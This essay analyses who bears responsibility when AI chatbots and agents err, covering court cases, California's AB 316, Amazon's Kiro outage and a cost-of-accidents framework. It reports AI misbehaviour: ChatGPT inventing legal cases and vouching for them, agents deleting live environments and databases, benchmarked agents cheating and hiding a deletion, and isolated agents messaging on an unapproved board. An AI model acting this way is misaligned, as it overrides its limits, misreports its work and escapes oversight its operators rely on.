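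Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct information. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the linked page more than the chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision has limited reach. It does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave information but took no action. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never submitted the relevant terms, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have worked. A prominent warning to double-check every answer might make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on the chatbot's answers. But it would be strange if a company could avoid responsibility for its own statements merely by telling customers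 not to rely on them.

Courts have been less forgiving of professionals who trust a chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. ChatGPT produced court decisions that did not exist, and a colleague signed the filing without checking the cases it cited. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because the lawyers had stood by the invented cases after others questioned them. He did not object in principle to the use of AI, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

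Moffatt and the New York lawyers both believed a plausible answer from a chatbot, but their positions differed. Air Canada supplied the chatbot and the answer was about its own policy, so Moffatt had good reason to assume the company knew it. The lawyers chose ChatGPT themselves and presented its output to a court as their own work. They asked ChatGPT to confirm its own answer, which was not an independent check, when they could have looked up the cases in a legal database.

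In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which dealt with invented citations, the High Court in London said that guidance to lawyers was not enough on its own and that those who run law firms and barristers' chambers have to take practical measures. Professional responsibility can therefore extend beyond the person who failed to check the citations to the people who organised the work.

### A driver and the maker of his car

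On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was entirely at fault (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. McGee had already settled with the victims, according to CBT News. The award against Tesla was $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Because more than four fifths of it was punitive,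 the total is a poor guide to how the jury divided fault. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

The arguments on appeal could apply to many products that depend on human supervision. The victims' lawyers said the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car available then would have prevented the crash. It adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system, and that drivers already know they have to watch the road. The extra braking might also have caused other crashes by reacting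 to obstacles that weren't there.

The Chamber's point about hindsight is fair, though it represents businesses and has an obvious interest in the outcome. Under Florida law, courts judge a product by the knowledge and technology available when the company made it. They also consider how the product performs when people use it "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", which can include careless use. Under one of the two tests they apply, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

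Developers of agents would face a similar question if courts applied these tests to them. The safeguards in the Tesla case resemble limits on where an agent can run, checks on whether its user is paying attention, and blocks on dangerous actions. Research has repeatedly shown that people approve harmful requests, so a developer would struggle to argue that such approvals were unforeseeable. But the Tesla case involves a death and Florida law, and a company that lost a database might have to rely on its contract with the developer instead.

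The UK has taken a different approach to self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised vehicle is a "user-in-charge" and generally can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while its self-driving feature is on. Instead, a company that has taken responsibility for the vehicle answers to the regulator. The user-in-charge still has duties, such as making sure the vehicle is insured, and loses this protection if they don't take over within the time allowed after the vehicle signals them to.

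This protection applies only in vehicles the government has authorised as able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching in case they need to intervene. A driver-assistance system that needs constant attention doesn't qualify, so a driver like McGee would get no protection. The government plans to have the scheme fully in operation in the second half of 2027. Most agents are more like McGee's Tesla than an authorised vehicle, because their developers still tell users to supervise them.

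### Blaming the AI

Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements would also fail in California. Under AB 316, a state law that took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by AI they developed, modified or used can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Under the law, the person who sues still has to prove the claim, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. Suppose one of the car-rental firms that lost their bookings sued PocketOS in California. PocketOS couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to delete the database, but it could argue that Railway should share the blame because the token had excessive permissions and the backups were deleted along with the data.

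AB 316 covers people who use AI as well as companies that develop it, so it prevents both from blaming the agent's autonomy.

### Consumers, professionals and operators

The cases come from different countries and areas of law, so they don't establish a single rule, but they suggest that the result depends on a person's role when the AI makes its mistake. Here, "operator" means someone who supervises a machine while it acts. The EU's AI Act uses the word more broadly, for providers and deployers, among others.

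| Role | What courts and legislators tend to expect | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer, who relies on a company's AI for information or a service | Ordinary good sense, but no cross-checking of the company's own statements | A clear warning, or an answer that nobody could reasonably believe |
| Professional, who uses AI to produce work that others rely on | A check against an independent source before signing | An error that a careful colleague would also have missed |
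| Operator, who supervises a machine while it acts | Attention, for as long as the product depends on it | A missing safeguard, or official authorisation to run without monitoring |

In these cases, experience with AI matters less than who chose the AI, who could check its output, and who else would rely on the result. Expertise in language models would not have given Moffatt access to Air Canada's internal rules. The New York lawyers knew little about ChatGPT, but they knew how to look up the cases it cited.

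One person can have all three roles in a day. The furniture retailer's manager is an operator when watching the agent archive customer records, a professional when signing accounts the agent prepared, and a consumer when asking an airline's chatbot about a refund.

Someone who runs an agent at home is harder to classify. If the agent misreads an instruction and sends a neighbour's medical letter to a mailing list, the user is a consumer in relation to the developer but an operator in relation to the neighbour. The EU's AI Act imposes no deployer duties on this person because the use is private. In a Californian court, the same person would be a defendant who "used" AI and could not argue in defence that the agent caused the harm autonomously.

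## Deciding how much responsibility to put on users

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, stopped working for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It said Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

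In a public rebuttal, Amazon traced the interruption to a misconfigured role (the set of permissions a person or program works under). Employees told the Financial Times that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems and added staff training.

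The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool. Amazon told the newspaper that this was also user error and had not affected a customer-facing service. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". One senior employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

### Two descriptions of the same events

Based on the published accounts, the interruption had at least three causes: the role had overly broad permissions, the agent chose to delete the environment, and nobody else had to approve the change. If any one of these had been absent, the interruption probably would not have happened. Both Amazon, which points to the role, and a critic who points to the deletion would therefore be naming a real cause.

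Amazon also said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The role's permissions did allow that, but the agent may still have made a difference, because an engineer with the same excessive permissions might have repaired the environment instead of deleting it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but to settle the question it would have to compare how often people and agents do damage when they have the same access.

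"User error" and "AI error" both leave out the deployer. Amazon was both the developer and the deployer of Kiro, and it employed the engineer. The published accounts don't establish who configured the role. If an administrator did, the engineer may not have known how much the agent could do. Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption, so its engineers were not entirely free to avoid AI tools.

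Amazon explained a later problem differently. In March 2026, Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that an internal Amazon note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors contributing to outages in the company's online shop. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. According to Fortune (2026), the company said its own systems had let one team's mistake do more damage than they should have. This explanation is more useful than "user error" because it identifies both the team's mistake and the company's failure to contain it.

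### The case for user responsibility

Only the user knows what the user wants. The furniture retailer's manager knows that customers with open complaints should stay in the live database, and agents rarely ask about a restriction that nobody has mentioned. Users also decide whether to delegate a job at all, and often what the agent can reach. An AWS spokesperson gave the vendor's version of this argument, quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*: "Kiro puts developers in control", since its users configure which actions it can take. (The "developers" here are the programmers who use Kiro.)

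Users benefit from delegating, too. If a clerk saves an afternoon by not checking the bills an agent prepared, it seems unfair for an overcharged customer to bear the cost.

Removing responsibility might also make users careless, a problem that economists call moral hazard. This argument from incentives doesn't show how much less care people would take. Many users would still be careful because they stand to lose their own files, money or reputation.

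The best reply is that a rule that makes users careful could make developers and deployers less so, because they also respond to incentives. If users always bear the loss, a developer has less reason to pay for a better stop control, and an employer has less reason to give reviewers enough time.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly hold someone responsible for an action when that person had little control over the automated system involved. Elish's historical work on aviation found that automated systems increasingly took over control of flight while responsibility stayed with the pilot. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and leaves the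 nearest human to take the blame.

The user can end up with the blame even when no one is looking for a scapegoat. An investigator who finds a click on "approve" has a name, a time and an obvious mistake. Decisions about default settings and staffing had made that mistake likely, but they may date from months earlier, and no single one looks like the cause.

A defender of user responsibility can reply that the idea of a crumple zone applies only to people with limited control. A freelance programmer who gives an agent a credential for every system, when a narrower one would do, has chosen freely, and calling that programmer a crumple zone would excuse carelessness. This seems right, but users may lack in practice the control they formally have. For example, a user can refuse a request to run a script, but has no way to judge whether to refuse if the prompt doesn't show what the script does.

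Elish told MIT Technology Review that regulators of self-driving cars should consider whether the safety driver's role is reasonable. Her recommendation avoids the choice between blaming the person and blaming the machine. The same question applies to an agent's supervisor, such as the clerk who has 400 claims to approve in a morning.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

A second objection is that supervising agents weakens the abilities users need to supervise them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who supervise agents, who also have to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan and foresee the consequences of each approval. According to the paper, this burden now falls almost entirely on users, who have few of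 the tools they need.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training may favour agents that produce such summaries. These summaries then make the next user's review even more superficial. The user who approved too quickly doesn't suffer most of the harm and can't see it happening. The developer collects the approvals, so it could compare a sample of them with independent checks of the work.

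The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. It answers that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. It also argues that better explanations won't solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, people seldom read them closely, and no interface fixes an excessive workload.

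The evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill is still weak. Some of it is programmers' published complaints about boredom, and some comes from research on other activities, such as an EEG study of people writing essays with AI. Passi also co-wrote the interviews with programmers and the laboratory fieldwork described in earlier sections, so their agreement with this paper is not fully independent evidence. But the case against relying on users doesn't depend on a lasting decline, because a lapse of attention during a single long session is enough to let a dangerous action through.

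Employees who want to do some jobs without the agent to maintain their skills need employers who allow the extra time. Defenders of user responsibility might answer that professionals, such as pilots, have to maintain their skills even when their tools do most of the work, but airlines schedule and pay for pilots' training.

### Four questions about a duty

Both sides are right about some users and some jobs. Four questions help decide whether a particular duty is fair, though they are a proposal and not a legal test.

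1. Could the user know about the problem, or about the risk of it?
2. Could the user act in time?
3. Did the user have the authority to act?
4. Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

The first three questions reflect an old principle in ethics, that people should answer only for what they could know about and control. A "no" to any of them is a strong reason not to blame the user, unless the user lacked knowledge, time or authority at the moment of the accident because of their own earlier choice. Nobody could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, but a programmer can decide the day before which credentials an agent can access. The questions therefore have to cover the whole period in which the user had a real choice.

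### The cheapest preventer

The fourth question comes from the economics of accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a main aim of the law should be to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them:

total cost = cost of precautions + cost of the accidents that still happen

One reason to place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply is that this party then has an incentive to take the precaution. Calabresi calls this party the "cheapest cost avoider".

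Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people use an agent that organises files. Every year it wrongly deletes files belonging to 100 of them, and each loss costs $5,000. Users could prevent 80 of these losses if they each spent two hours a year on extra backups, time worth $40 per user. The developer could prevent the same number by keeping deleted files for 48 hours.

| Precaution | Cost of the precaution | Cost of the remaining losses | Total |
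|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Extra backups by every user | $4,000,000 | $100,000 | $4,100,000 |
| A 48-hour delay by the developer | $150,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Both precautions work equally well, but the backups cost eight times as much as all the deletions combined. The developer has the advantage of paying once to protect everyone, while each user has to repeat the effort.

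Responsibility should shift to the user when preventing a mistake depends on something only the user knows. The manager can write "leave out anyone with an open complaint" in ten seconds. Without that instruction, the developer would have to make the agent ask every user about every conceivable exception to get the same result.

Knowledge of the risk matters as well as the burden of the precaution. In a later article (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed asking which party is in the best position to weigh the risk of an accident against the burden of preventing it, and to act on the result. A user might be able to prevent an accident with a ten-second check but not know about the danger, while the developer has received reports of it from hundreds of other customers. A precaution can also burden people who don't want it, as when a 48-hour delay holds up someone who needs to erase a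 stranger's medical records immediately. Often the least burdensome arrangement involves two parties, such as a developer who provides a spending limit and a user who chooses the amount.

By these criteria, the engineer and Amazon share responsibility for the Kiro interruption. The engineer may not have known how broad the role was. If the engineer could have kept Kiro's approval requests switched on, there was probably time to refuse the deletion, and letting the agent work unattended on a live system was careless. But Amazon could have required a second reviewer for every engineer with one rule, and could have limited the role itself. Amazon therefore could have prevented the accident with the least effort, even if "user error" accurately describes what the engineer did. Amazon later made review mandatory, which shows that the precaution was feasible but doesn't prove that the company was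 negligent before, since an accident can reveal a risk that nobody had taken seriously.

### How the choice of model changes the user's burden

A user's burden depends heavily on how often the agent misbehaves. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating here means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly, or crossing a boundary to reach the goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

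Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. The next table applies the idea behind the first section's formula to five of the models. It shows how many cheating runs would get past a user who catches 40% of them, and what share a user would have to catch to let through as little cheating as someone who uses GPT-6.2 Astra and checks nothing.

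| Model | Runs with cheating | Missed per 1,000 runs by a user who catches 40% | Share to catch to match GPT-6.2 Astra unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 5 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 25 | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 48 | 90% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 305 | 98.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 377 | 98.7% |

No study described in earlier sections found people catching close to 98% of an agent's hidden errors. In the coding experiment, feedback and practice together reduced the share of defects people missed by about a third. Switching from the worst model in this test to the best reduces cheating by a factor of nearly 80. The difference between Google's two models also shows that a high cheating rate is avoidable, even within one company's products.

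These rates aren't forecasts of harm in everyday work, because 25 scenarios can't represent that work and not all cheating does damage. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best few models is therefore uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between them and the worst models. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

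A low score on cheating doesn't make a model safe in other ways. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in the tracker's test of resistance to prompt injection. Someone has to compare results like these with the job the agent will do. An employee usually can't, because the employer picks the model, and one of the programmers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't know who had chosen theirs. The developer can lower the cheating rate, and the deployer can choose a model with a low one. An employee who has neither the knowledge nor the authority to make these choices shouldn't be blamed for the resulting errors.

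### Consumers, employees and specialists

The same duty can be fair for one user and unreasonable for another. In the following table, the consumer has an agent that orders groceries and household goods. The employee is a retailer's clerk who works with an agent the company set up. The specialist is a programmer who configures a coding agent and sells the results.

| Job | Consumer | Employee | Specialist |
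|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | State the budget, the quantities and any allergy. | State the exceptions that belong to the job, such as a disputed invoice. | Name the exact system and say how far the operation may go. |
| Setting permissions | Choose a spending limit, if the app offers one. | Report access that the job doesn't need. | Use narrow credentials and keep a backup that the agent can't reach. |
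| Supervising the run | Answer a clear question before payment. | Respond to warnings, given the time and the power to stop the agent. | Test the stop control and be present for risky steps. |
| Checking the result | Compare the order and the charge with the request. | Make the checks that someone trained for the job would make. | Test the work independently of the agent. |

Users can reasonably bear the most responsibility when they specify the task, because they know what they want, have time to write it down and can decide what to write. Adding a sentence takes almost no effort. This responsibility still has limits, because a consumer who asks for "the cheapest coffee" may not know that the agent could start a monthly subscription to get a discount. A developer that has seen this happen to other customers can make the agent ask before subscribing.

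The three users differ in their ability to manage an agent's permissions. A consumer who reads "allow access to your account" can't tell whether the agent will be able to change the delivery address, so the consumer lacks the knowledge to carry out the duty. The clerk may see that the agent can open payroll files but have no authority to change that. The specialist normally has both the knowledge and the authority, but can't use a narrow credential if the service provider doesn't offer one.

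Supervision most often fails because people don't have enough time to do it. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to remain isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. No one person, however expert, could have read the messages as they arrived. A barrier between the agents would not have depended on anyone reading them. It is fair to expect users to respond to a clear warning, but not to watch continuously for a problem that may cause damage in seconds.

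When checking the result, the consumer can easily see that a charge is too high and knows best what they ordered. Checking is harder for the employee and the specialist because some defects are invisible without the right test. Even the advanced programmers in the coding study missed more than two in five defects. The employee and the specialist should therefore have to make a sensible check, but missing a defect should not by itself count as carelessness. The specialist owes a more thorough check than the employee because clients pay for that expertise and often cannot repeat the check themselves.

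### What each party should do

The following division is a judgement based on the four questions and the evidence in earlier sections.

| Area | User | Deployer | Developer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | State the result, the target and any exception the agent can't discover. | Turn limits that apply to every job into settings. | Make the agent ask when a missing detail could lead to irreversible harm. | Only the user knows the intention, but nobody remembers every prohibition every time. |
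| Access | Grant or request only what the job needs. | Issue narrow credentials, protect the backups and require a second person for changes to live systems. | Start with narrow permissions and explain them in plain words. | One good default protects every user. |
| Approvals | Read requests for irreversible actions. | Keep the number of requests low enough to read. | Show the exact target and the consequence. | A person can't judge an action without time and information. |
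| Stopping | Stop the agent when something looks wrong. | Let staff do so without asking a manager. | Make the control work immediately, however the user phrases the command. | A user can't repair a stop control during an emergency. |
| Finished work | Make a check that would expose the likeliest mistake. | Allow time for it, and arrange an independent review of costly work. | Make the agent report failures and link its results to evidence. | People miss many hidden defects, so a single reviewer is weak protection. |
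| Skill and attention | Take part in practice, and say when the work is too difficult or too fast. | Provide breaks, unaided work and tests with planted errors. | Don't count quick approvals as proof of good work. | The employer controls the schedule, and the developer controls the training data. |
| Model | Report repeated misbehaviour. | Compare models on tests relevant to the job. | Reduce misbehaviour and publish the results. | Most employees can't choose or inspect the model. |

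Several of the deployer's duties in the table come from Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit when its output is approved. An employer that rewards clerks for the number of claims they process creates this conflict of interest, even if its written policy requires careful review. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data to judge performance. An employer can reduce this problem by using the test errors a reviewer misses to decide when that person needs a break or more practice, but not to decide pay.

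Some of the developer's duties will be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a developer that adds useful interruptions may lose customers to one that doesn't. Competition alone is therefore unlikely to produce enough of these interruptions. A large employer can require them as a condition of purchase, but an individual customer can't.

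A person who runs an agent alone has no separate deployer. A specialist can reasonably take on most of the deployer's duties, because configuring systems is part of their work. But consumers can't be expected to compare models or design an approval process just to order groceries. For consumer products, the developer has to cover these duties through the product's defaults, or limit what the agent can do until the defaults do.

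### When nobody could cheaply have prevented the harm

Some harm will remain even if everyone meets the requirements in the table. An agent with sensible permissions, a good model and an attentive user may still send a customer's private letter to the wrong person. Nobody is then at fault under the four questions, but someone still has to bear the customer's loss.

Calabresi treated spreading the cost of accidents as a separate aim from preventing them. A company that uses agents can buy insurance and include the premium in its prices, so that everyone who benefits from the cheaper service pays a little towards the damage. Otherwise, the injured customer would pay for all of it, despite having no part in the decision to use an agent.

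*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, reaches a similar conclusion based on fairness instead of cost. It argues that delegating work that requires care to a machine that can't care wrongs the people affected, even when it is efficient and low in risk, and that this can justify liability without ordinary fault. The argument is controversial, because a customer might prefer a careful machine to a tired clerk. But it focuses on the organisation that chose to delegate rather than the employee who happened to be supervising the agent that day.
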